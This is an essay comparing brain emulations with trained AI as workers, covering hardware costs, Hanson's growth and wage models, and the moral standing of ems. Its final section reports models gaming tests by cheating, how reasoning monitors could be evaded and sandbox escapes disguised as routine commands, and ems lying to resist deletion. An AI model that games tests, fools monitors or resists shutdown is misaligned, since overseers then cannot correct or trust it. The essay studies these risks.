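The main cost of running an emulation is chips. Scanning the brain would also be expensive, but the owner could spread that cost over any number of copies, whereas each copy needs its own chips for as long as it runs.

### Chips for one brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed for two human emulations, one simple and one more detailed. In the detailed one, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. The computer updates every part 10,000 times a second. Each update takes about 8 arithmetic operations for a synapse and 345 for a neuron:

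- 170 trillion synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 86 billion neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 67 trillion such operations a second, so this emulation needs about 200,000 H100s. The chip is much faster at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, but a brain's connections are too scattered for an emulation to benefit from that speed.

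Even 200,000 chips would be too few, because they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse at every update requires 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹², so the emulation would need about nine million chips.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. If a neuron fires about once a second, a typical synapse receives no signal in 9,999 of every 10,000 updates. Between signals, its state drifts back to rest along a known curve, so the computer can skip the synapse until the next signal arrives and then calculate the drift in one step. That takes about 100 operations per signal, instead of 80,000 every second. The synapses then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the total falls to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, which is about 5,000 chips' worth.

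Neurons benefit much less. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 synapses per neuron. If each delivers one signal a second, the neuron gets about one signal per update and is never idle. Tracking the signals also takes work, so the real saving might be tenfold to fiftyfold.

At this point, memory is the limit. The chips have to store every synapse, whether or not it is active, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) also attributes the limits on human-scale models to memory and communication rather than arithmetic.

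| What the chips store | Memory (petabytes) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed case, without lasting plasticity | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| With lasting plasticity, at 32 bytes per synapse | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| The same, with less precise numbers | 3.6 | 45,000 |
| The same, without the weakest half of the synapses | 1.8 | 23,000 |
| The same, without the weakest three-quarters | 0.9 | 11,000 |

A reasonable range is therefore about 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as a middle figure. Estimates in the lower half assume that the emulation leaves out weak synapses, and nobody has tested how many it could lose before it behaved differently.

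### From $40,000 an hour to a wage

At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour, so the em would cost 200 times as much and, at that price, would displace hardly anyone.

Seven halvings would cut the cost by a factor of 128 and eight by a factor of 256, so closing the gap takes between seven and eight. How long that would take depends on which hardware trend continues:

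| Trend | Years to improve 200-fold |
|---|---|
| Chips' peak speed, tripling every two years | 10 |
| Memory per dollar, growing tenfold every 4.8 years (the trend up to 2008) | 11 |
| Memory of leading supercomputers, up 540-fold from 2004 to 2024 | 17 |
| Speed of reading from memory, up 1.6-fold every two years | 23 |

Memory is the limit, so 10 years is probably too optimistic. Only the 2008 trend measures improvement per dollar, so the others are accurate only if chips and supercomputers don't become more expensive.

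Rental prices have recently risen rather than fallen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. At the $2.74 that customers were paying, the em would cost about $55,000 an hour, and that cost would have to halve just over eight times to close the gap.

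Long extrapolations have also failed. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap projected that, on its most optimistic trend, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019. Supercomputers in the class of El Capitan, which reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, typically cost about $600 million.

### The same hour beside trained AI

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026), from the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai, listed the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $1.08 per million output tokens in early November. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, so writing it would cost about a third of a cent. If a brain emulation needed three hours to write the same memo, the memo would cost $120,000.

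That comparison is unfair to the em because tokens and hours measure different things. An agent may read many files, reason at length and throw away several drafts before it produces the memo. If it uses 1,000 times as many tokens as the memo contains, at a much higher price of $30 per million, the bill is $90. An hour of checking by a senior employee would bring the total to $290, compared with $600 if that employee wrote the memo in three hours.

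Comparing the two routes by number of chips avoids the problem of units. If one copy of a large language model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, the em's 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, and each copy can serve several users at once. Even if future models need 100 chips per copy, the same chips could run 200 copies.

In late 2026, there is still a lot of work that trained AI can't do. But for the $40,000 that an hour of an em's work would cost, an employer could hire 200 senior people for an hour. At that price, an em would make sense only if the job needed a particular person's knowledge and that person was dead or unavailable.

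### Simpler models and more chemistry

The largest uncertainty is how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap lists the operations and memory needed at each of its levels of detail. The costs below are for enough H100s to meet both requirements, at $2 an hour each.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Memory (terabytes) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of about 1,000 neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | $1,250 |
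| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | $200,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | $300 million |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1 million | $300 billion |
| Proteome | 10²⁶ | 10 million | $3 trillion |

The world economy produces roughly $13 billion of goods and services an hour. A brain emulation that had to track small molecules throughout the brain would cost more than 20 times that per hour. One that had to follow individual molecules would need 10⁴³ operations a second.

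The roadmap's figure for electrophysiology is far above that of Zanichelli and colleagues, mainly because it divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments instead of five. Its spiking network is expensive because it assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, about six times as many as theirs, and has to store them all.

Simpler neuron models would reduce computation more than cost. The roadmap cites one by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces slightly more kinds of firing than the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, with about a ninetieth of the computation. With such neurons, a few hundred chips could do the arithmetic for a whole brain, but the emulation would still need the other chips to store the synapses.

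Specialised hardware has the same difficulty. Hala Point, an Intel system that computes only when signals arrive, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 of these systems for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses.

Carlsmith reached a much lower figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than 30 experts. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. About 15 H100s can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, at a cost of $30 an hour.

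But Carlsmith estimated how much computing a machine needs to match a brain's abilities, given the right software, and he set memory aside. An em has to keep the synapses that make it a particular person, while a designed system can store what it knows in any way that works. His estimate is therefore more encouraging for designed AI than for emulation.

Modelling plasticity and brain chemistry adds to the cost of emulation. Most rules for lasting plasticity need little arithmetic, because synapses change slowly or only when neurons fire. Rules that track calcium at each synapse could need several times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out lasting plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and glia. Neuromodulators and glia would add little if they matter only as averages over small regions, but if every synapse needs its own record of dozens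 of molecules, the memory needed could grow more than tenfold.

### Compressing an em

Developers often train a small language model to imitate a large one because the small one is much cheaper to run. The owner of an em could try the same thing by training a smaller network on the em's activity. If each region of the brain had clear inputs and outputs, the owner could train a replacement for one region at a time, using every spike as data. If the owner could use only what the em said and did, each hour of running it would provide far less information.

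A network could probably learn to imitate the em's next few seconds. Reproducing how a person's knowledge and opinions change over a year is much harder, because the network may need to be trained on examples of such changes. Running the em for one year at human speed to produce a single example would cost about $350 million.

A compressed em might also only simulate the original em, giving the same answers without the processes that produced them. It would then be an AI trained on an unusually expensive source of data, and would have to compete with models trained on ordinary text.

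### Human-scale runs so far

Several teams have run models with about as many neurons as a human brain. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. He didn't have the memory to store the synapses, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them.

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. The model's speed depended on how often its neurons fired:

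| Average firing rate (per second) | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|
| 7 | 65 seconds |
| 15 | 79 seconds |
| 30 | 119 seconds |

The often-quoted figure of about 1/120 of real time is for the busiest case. The chips were older and had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, so H100s should do better. But the model was much simpler than the detailed case. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, had at most about 1,000 synapses per neuron on average, advanced in one-millisecond steps and couldn't learn.

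In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a larger run, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They left out plasticity because they thought biologists didn't yet know enough to set its values across a whole brain. The run sustained 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1% of the nodes' peak. Running the detailed em in real time on 20,000 H100s would require about 24% of peak. That may be achievable, since detailed neurons give each chip more arithmetic to do on data it already holds, but no run of this size has come close to it.

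Both teams set the connections between regions from MRI scans, which show bundles of fibres but not synapses, and filled in the individual synapses at random. A computer can recreate random synapses from a short formula instead of storing them. In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues used this method, along with a more compact index, to cut memory use to 22% of the original. Recreating synapses from a formula wouldn't work for an em. The computer would have to store the synapses a lawyer has acquired over her career, because nobody has a formula for them.

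### How fast an em could think

In the detailed model, each update simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity, so the chips must finish each update within 100 microseconds to run in real time. This limit falls to 10 microseconds at ten times human speed and 0.1 microseconds at 1,000 times.

With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes an H100 about 22 microseconds, or 11 with less precise numbers. The chips also have to process synapses and exchange signals, so about five times human speed is a plausible maximum. Memory determines how many chips the em needs, so running it faster adds nothing to the cost. At that speed, the em would do five hours' work in an hour for $40,000, or $8,000 per hour of work, which is still 40 times the cost of a senior professional.

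Hanson expects ems typically to run 1,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, each neuron update would have to take a tenth of a microsecond, which would require more than two million chips. The chips would cost over $4 million an hour, but each hour of the em's own time would cost only about $4,400, because the fast em makes better use of its memory. Communication is the harder problem, because a message on LineShine takes about one microsecond to make a single hop, and the em should finish ten updates in that time.

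Some signals can arrive after the next update. In Feng and colleagues' model, signals between processes take effect after an average of 76 steps, much like the delay along a long axon in a brain, and the software uses that time to send them in the background. Light covers 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so physics doesn't rule out an em at 1,000 times human speed, but Hanson has in mind hardware that nobody has built yet. On chips like today's, the first ems would think at roughly the speed of the people they were copied from.

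## What kinds of workers each route would produce

A brain emulation (em) of an experienced lawyer would have all her professional skills, including those she uses without thinking, such as sensing when the other side is bluffing. A trained AI system has been trained on far more legal text than she has read, but it may handle a hard clause well and then miss something any junior lawyer would notice. The two kinds of worker would also have much in common, because some of the most striking traits in Hanson's account of ems come from being software rather than from being copies of people.

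### Traits that any software worker has

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that a computer file can represent any robot's mind. Its owner can therefore copy it, back it up, move it across the world in seconds and restart it after a breakdown. AI companies already train a model once and run as many copies as customers will pay for, so an accounting firm can rent much more help in the last week of the tax year and stop paying the week after.

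Copies also share their weaknesses. A model that misreads a new tax rule will probably misread it for every client, and a thousand ems copied from one accountant would do the same. Hanson accepted in 1994 that a large family of copies would think too much alike for some creative trades, but he thought they might do better than a mixed group in contract law, because clients who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the rest.

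Both kinds of worker can run at different speeds. Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed for a typical em is a compromise, because fast ems have to be near each other, while slow ems' jobs would change soon after they finished training. Even at 16 times human speed, an em would notice the signal delay from a colleague more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

### What comes with a whole person

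The cost of running an em depends on its brain, whatever its job. Hanson made this point on The Jim Rutt Show when discussing a science-fiction episode in which a company sells emulations of a singer to her fans, but nobody uses ems for anything else. He said that if ems were cheap enough to be a fan's companion, they would be cheap enough to do everything.

This is why he expects ems to replace people in nearly all jobs within a short time, though not all at once. An em needs about the same hardware whatever its job, so as hardware prices fell, ems would become competitive with a $200-an-hour lawyer before a $20-an-hour clerk. If prices fell tenfold every five years or so, the clerk would face that competition about five years after the lawyer. The best-paid desk jobs would go first, whereas earlier machines mostly took over routine work.

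Employers could also be very choosy. If one scan can supply any number of workers, employers have little reason to copy the second-best candidate. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred people who are most productive as ems, and he compares these people to Nobel Prize winners and Olympic champions. The ems would mostly be clever, conscientious workaholics at the peak of their careers, which he puts at about age 40 to 50.

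The first ems would probably be a less impressive group. Scanning would destroy the brain, so Hanson expects the first ems to come from volunteers. Few outstanding 45-year-olds in good health are likely to agree to be scanned. Early employers might have to choose among ems of people who were old, ill or unusually adventurous.

Hanson treats brain emulations (ems) as black boxes. An owner can switch an em on and off, copy it and change its speed, but can't transfer its Spanish to another em that knows tax law. The owner would have to teach the second em Spanish. Designed AI is easier to shape, so developers can build a small, cheap model that only sorts invoices, or a driving system that can't hold a conversation. But they have to produce each ability, and some are much harder to produce than others. Designed AI therefore tends to take over some of a job's tasks first, while an em can do nearly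 all of them from the start.

### One job on both routes

A hospital ward manager's job mixes paperwork, judgement and physical presence. The table gives a plausible order in which each kind of machine could take over her tasks.

| Task | Trained AI | Em of an experienced ward manager |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the nurses' rota and ordering supplies | Early, because the rules are clear and errors easy to spot | At once |
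| Writing budget and incident reports | Early, if someone checks the facts | At once |
| Deciding which patient gets the next free bed | Later, because some of the relevant facts are in no record | After a few weeks of getting to know the ward |
| Dealing with an angry family | Drafts a letter early, handles the conversation later | By video, almost at once |
| Noticing that a good nurse is about to quit | Late | After getting to know the staff, though less well by video |
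| Helping at the bedside in an emergency | Needs a capable robot | Needs a capable robot |

With trained AI, the manager keeps her job and gets back the hours she used to spend on the rota and reports. She may spend them with patients and staff, or the hospital may give her a second ward and not replace the colleague who ran it. So far, employers seem mostly to have rearranged work. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* quotes a 2026 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that Danish workplaces had adopted chatbots widely and created new tasks around them. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 2% on pay or hours. But that was before agents could do a week's software work, so the study is a weak guide to the next few years.

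An emulated ward manager would start like a manager hired from another hospital, who knows the work but not the people. The hospital could teach one emulation its computer systems and procedures and then copy it for 20 wards, where each copy would get to know its own staff. Each ward would still need someone there who could lift a patient or take over from a panicking junior. A senior nurse might do that for less than a manager's salary.

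People keep doing bedside work on both routes until robots improve. Ems have an advantage in the work in the middle of the table, which depends on tact and unwritten knowledge. If trained AI learned to do that work first, a hospital would have little reason to pay for an em.

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's 1994 example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having a double, and may agree if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, even if it had to repay a loan for its hardware. As long as wages stay above that level, she has the same reason to agree again. One lawyer who thinks this way is enough to bring down wages for the whole profession, and her copies may come to make up a large share of it.

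In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the wage at which this process stops:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of copies) + extra payoff

The extra payoff is the amount needed to get at least two good ems to compete for a type of job. Suppose hardware costs $5 an hour, training a tax specialist costs $2 million, and each copy works 20,000 hours in its career. Training then adds $1 to the cost of each hour if there are 100 copies, but only one cent if there are 10,000, which brings the wage down to $5.01 plus the extra payoff.

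Rest would cost more than training. An em that works for eight hours and rests for 16 uses $120 of hardware a day, or $15 per hour of work. A copy that an employer makes in the morning and ends after eight hours of work costs $5 an hour. Hanson thinks the saving is so large that most working ems would be short-lived copies. He imagines a plumber who remembers 20 years of working two hours a day. Each day a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job, and only one went on to the next day.

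Brain emulations ("ems") that forgot each day's events would be better suited to plumbing than to running a hospital ward, where a manager with no memory of the day before would be useless. Hanson has said that workers in many jobs gain by learning about their customers, tools and suppliers. Ems in such jobs would have to keep their memories and pay for their rest, so they would cost up to three times as much per hour.

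### Hanson's growth model

Cheap copies would also change how fast the economy can grow. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled this with a standard equation for what an economy produces. With his example values it is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and people's training. Doubling K alone raises output by 41%. Doubling both K and L raises it by 68%, but today nobody can double the number of workers quickly.

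Hanson then lets labour include machines that can replace people. While those machines cost more than people, nobody buys them. Once they are cheaper, investors build as many as they can profitably use. If *a* is the growth rate of technology, *h* that of the human population and *c* the rate at which computer prices fall, steady growth in output is

- before: (a + 0.25h + 0.02c) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)
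- after: (a + 0.27c) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

Hanson sets *a* at 1% and *h* at 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 35%. Growth then jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Most of the increase comes from the coefficient on *c* rising from 0.02 to 0.27, because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do.

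Before the switch, wages rise with output per person. Afterward, wages fall as fast as computer prices, though people who own a steady share of the capital can still get richer. In a more realistic version, machines take over one type of job after another. If people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th-percentile job, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in about four years.

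The model assumes that companies can build machines instantly, that nothing wears out and that computer prices keep halving. If prices halved every four years instead, the same formula would give a doubling time of nearly three years. If customers still wanted people to provide some services, Hanson's estimate of the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 27. But he was cautious in assuming that technology would improve no faster in a booming economy.

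The paper also cites his projection from past growth, which gave 2025 as the median date for the world economy to start doubling every year or two. That hasn't happened, though he warned that the date was very uncertain.

### Could the economy double in a month?

Hanson bases his forecast of monthly doubling on two other arguments in *The Age of Em*, one of which is that machine shops and factories can now make a quantity of machines equal to their own in about one to three months. An em economy could make its workers in factories too.

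The other argument extends a historical pattern. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years since industrialization. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first change and 67-fold at the second. Another jump in that range would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the pattern gives no reason to think that ems would cause the next one.

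Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review on Econlib. He listed obstacles such as zoning laws, regulation and scarce natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming and industry. He argued that obstacles delayed both changes but didn't prevent them, and that a city or nation that removed its own obstacles might soon dominate the world. Caplan replied that faster growth runs into more obstacles, and an economy must clear them ever more quickly. He put the chance of monthly doubling, given that ems exist, at no more than one in a million.

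Odds of one in a million are far too confident for a kind of economy nobody has seen, especially since growth has already sped up more than fiftyfold twice. But Caplan is right that the slowest essential input limits how fast the economy can grow. When a reader asked what all these ems would produce, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. If everything else could double in a month but a new chip factory took two years to build, the number of ems could grow only as fast as existing factories could supply chips. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, similarly consider growth that accelerates for a while and then runs into limits such as land or energy. Doubling every year or two looks possible if machines can do nearly every job, including building power stations, but monthly doubling needs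 much stronger evidence than Hanson has offered.

### Sharing the work on equal hardware

Ems would compete with other software as well as with people. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he expects ems to win back tasks from other software because they would run on the same cheap hardware. Suppose a person charges $50 for an hour's work that a clumsy program does for $1. The program gets the work even if the customer would prefer the person's version. If an em could do the work as well as the person for 50 cents, the customer would switch to the em. After that, better hardware would help both kinds of software equally, so each would keep the tasks it did better and the division of tasks would change slowly.

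An em's advantage would be smallest in narrow tasks. A reader of a later Caplan post, on Econlib (2016), asked whether anyone really expects to put an em of the world's best taxi driver in every driverless car. The em would include traits that driving doesn't require, such as the driver's sense of humour, and the passenger would pay for the hardware to run them. Waymo's cars already carry passengers without such traits. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, compared ems to the fighter pilots in *Star Wars* in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Real air forces were already moving towards drones, but the film's fighters have human pilots because audiences want human characters. He suspected that Hanson's future was full of humanlike workers for the same reason.

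Taxis are consistent with Hanson's theory, since he leaves many narrow tasks to ordinary software. It is harder to say how many tasks would still need a whole person. In 2017 he polled his Twitter followers on how software like that in human brains would do against familiar kinds of software. He reported in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that only a quarter expected the human kind to lose badly. Those who thought it would lose in the long run mostly expected entirely new kinds of software to appear. Hanson found this reason vague, and noted that a new kind would start with less investment behind it.

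Large language models, which came soon afterwards, are arguably such a new kind, and companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them. A copy of one needs far fewer chips than an em. Even if both ran on the same hardware, trained AI would therefore take over every task that both could do well, and ems could be used only for the work that it did badly.

### Would employers keep ems human?

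Caplan and Alexander both doubt that ems would stay much like the people they came from. Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and would own the copies as slaves. In *Robin's Turing Test* (Bet On It), he says the motive would be profit, because the owner of a docile slave spends nothing on forcing it to work. If he is right, an em would differ little from any other AI, and Hanson's chapters on em romance and religion would be irrelevant. Caplan estimated that 90% or more of the details in Hanson's book are wrong.

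Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, another post on Hanson's blog, Caplan reported that 80% of their claims were wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same notes and said half of those depended on ems being literally robot-like. So even by Hanson's count, Caplan rejected about 30% of the claims on other grounds.

Their disagreement is partly about what makes people productive. Hanson argued that threats of pain work only for routine physical labour, and that torturing the world's few hundred most productive people would not make them more productive. Caplan replied that the research behind this argument covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit, and they built a bomb quickly. This is a real counterexample, but the scientists also had privileges and, in many cases, a cause they believed in, so it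 doesn't show that fear was the main reason they succeeded.

Alexander expects employers to alter ems instead of just selecting them. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one region of an em's brain without side effects elsewhere, test it on thousands of copies and restore a backup if it went wrong. An employer who controlled an em's sense of reward could make the em want nothing but its work. A reader of Hanson's response noted that such research would be very profitable. If a modified em did the same work with 10% less computing, copies of it could take over an industry.

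In that response, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says critics underrate what ordinary human habits contribute. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, even when well motivated. People whose minds wander sometimes notice problems nobody asked about. Those who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He adds that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding medical job, would probably not achieve more on drugs that stopped his mind from wandering.

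Hanson's answer is convincing for a ward manager, who may be most useful when she is chatting in the corridor, but much less so for someone who checks invoices all day. Trained AI is likely to take over invoice checking anyway. If employers used ems at all, they would probably use them for jobs that need a fairly complete person, so they would have reason to be careful about what they removed from them.

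Alexander also made two fair criticisms of the evidence for the book's timeline. Hanson preferred his own conversations with AI researchers to surveys of hundreds of them, but he didn't ask neuroscientists when emulation would be possible. He also cited a study of government spending on crop research to support his claim that extra research funding brings much less than proportionate progress.

### How much of the wage argument applies to trained AI

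Hanson's growth model applies to any machine that can replace a worker, and his paper mentions brain emulations only as one possible kind. Trained AI already meets the condition that copying is nearly free, and several companies compete to sell it. It doesn't yet meet the most important condition, which is being able to do the whole job.

Until it does, the effect on pay can be positive or negative. If AI does the ward manager's paperwork, an hour of her remaining work may become more valuable. In theory, even full automation could raise or lower wages. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains that output would rise while the share paid as wages fell, and wages are the product of the two.

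Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens if AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Wages then settle at the value of the computing it would take to replace a person. If chips worth $5,000 a year could do an accountant's work, no employer would pay a human accountant more than that. But hiring her would free those chips for other uses, so her work would still be worth about $5,000. Even if her pay stops falling, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing.

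Restrepo's result depends on computing becoming abundant enough for every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption by allowing physical tasks to need far more computing than mental ones. If physical tasks need enough, people can go on doing essential physical work for a very long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income as the economy grows. On this account, a nurse would keep her bargaining power longer than an office manager would, whether an em or trained AI took over the office work.

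The two routes differ in who receives the payment. An autonomous brain emulation would earn a wage and spend nearly all of it on its own hardware. With a language model, the company that rents it out receives the payment, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. In both cases, a human accountant's pay would be limited to roughly what it costs to run the machine she competes with.

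## Motives, control and moral standing of machine workers

An employer would give a machine worker access to accounts, files and customers, so its motives matter as well as its price. A brain emulation, or em, would get its motives from a particular person, whose record the employer could check. A trained AI system gets whatever motives it has from training, which its developers only partly understand. Some writers conclude that ems would be safer workers. But if an em is a person, switching it off or altering it would be morally serious.

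### Inherited values

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls ems a relatively known quantity because they would have human values. A designed system could have a much wider range of goals, and she thinks most of them would be fatal to people if something powerful enough pursued them. She also showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder that human values have drawbacks.

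In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised two doubts about copying human motives, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book. People are often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor template, and copying someone's values may require a more accurate model than copying her ability to work. An emulation of a lawyer might draft contracts as well as she does but lack whatever makes her refuse a bribe.

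In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder argues that an em might seem normal at first and then drift, like someone on long-term medication, if the rules for how its brain changes over hours and days were slightly wrong. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment processing seems robust, but these slower rules seem much more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. At worst, djbinder thinks, an em with slightly wrong rules could be "effectively drunk or insane".

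Hanson used a similar comparison to argue that an imperfect em could still hold a job. Both points can be right, since an accountant may still add correctly after a few drinks but be easier to talk into fraud.

Even a perfect copy of a person would live in circumstances the original never faced, and djbinder doubts that anyone's good character would reliably survive them. For example, a lawyer might have earned her reputation for honesty while she had colleagues, a family and a career to lose, but her em might wake up as a company's property, with no body and a thousand other copies.

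### Testing copies and resetting them

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way to deal with drift in an em's values. The owner saves an em's state, so every copy made from it starts with the same loyalties, and then puts some copies through psychological tests and staged temptations. If they pass, the owner uses fresh copies for real work and deletes each one before experience can change its values.

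This works best if the ems accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related ems that will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, and he expects competition to favour such groups. A government could staff its whole police force with copies of one tested em. Such a force might protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Two hostile states could also use such copies to enforce a treaty. Joint teams would inspect both countries, and resetting the inspectors afterwards would stop them from taking military secrets home.

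Competition could also damage the values that testing was supposed to protect. If a software change made ems more productive but risked driving them insane or changing their values, Shulman thinks owners might have to adopt it or go out of business.

Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow very large. He points out in *Shulman On Superorgs* that people share values closely within a family or a firm but much less across a nation, and that property and contracts already let people with different values cooperate. He adds that copies adapt to different tasks and may be impossible to merge again. Resetting an em to its tested state erases everything the em has learned since the test, so a hospital could not reset its ward manager every night. But the longer an em keeps its memories, the less reliably the original test predicts its behavior.

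Language models already work much as Shulman proposes. Their weights usually stay fixed between updates, and each new conversation starts from the same tested state. Few people object, because few think that ending a conversation harms anyone.

### Shutdown and oversight

The makers of designed AI can at least write down the conduct they want. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code will guide development from 2027. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

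Training isn't guaranteed to produce a model that follows written rules. Some of the models METR tested got passing scores by cheating. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks the company checks for, meaning that a model undermines human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

One of the main ways to catch such behaviour is to read a model's reasoning, since many models write out their steps before they act. This check would fail if a model could solve a hard problem without writing out its steps, or could control what it wrote. A monitor that saw only the model's actions would have less evidence. For example, if a model tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, each of its commands might look like ordinary work.

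An em's thoughts would be even harder to read, because it wouldn't write them out. Its owner could record the activity of all 86 billion neurons, but nobody knows how to find a plan to steal money in such a recording. djbinder argues that people can see much more of what happens inside a language model than they could inside an em, and will have put far more effort into testing the model. Employers have long experience of judging people, though, and references and audits would work on ems too. Staged tests might work less well, because an em who knew how owners test ems would suspect any unusually tempting offer.

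Developers who find a fault in a language model can train it further. Shulman describes the equivalent for a brain emulation, which is to alter its software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and the owner would delete the failures. If emulations are people, the owner would be performing medical experiments on them without their consent, and deleting them would be killing.

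Shutting down an em could also mean pausing it, restoring it from an earlier backup or deleting it. Pausing it does little direct harm if someone restarts it, though its friends may have aged in the meantime. Restoring last month's backup destroys a month of memories. Deletion looks like death, but people disagree about whether it is when another copy survives. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies.

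An em who agreed with the first group might accept deletion calmly if a copy from the night before carried on. An em who agreed with the second group would have strong reasons to resist, and could lie as well as a person can. Developers can try to build an AI system that doesn't want to continue existing, but nearly everyone they could scan already wants to keep living.

Hanson answers that ems could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone copies them, including deletion when they can no longer pay to keep running. This is better than no consent, but an em who faces deletion years later may have changed her mind. Courts don't enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, and they might also refuse to enforce a contract to be deleted.

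### Why a copy has the stronger claim

Something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* gives the example of someone who kicks a dog with its owner's permission. The kick still harms the dog, even though it doesn't wrong the owner. Likewise, owning a program wouldn't settle whether a company may hurt it.

The argument for the moral standing of ems starts from the fact that people have experiences and can suffer. A faithful em reproduces the internal causes of a person's behaviour. If experience depends on how those causes are organised and not on what they are made of, a view philosophers call functionalism, then the em has experiences too.

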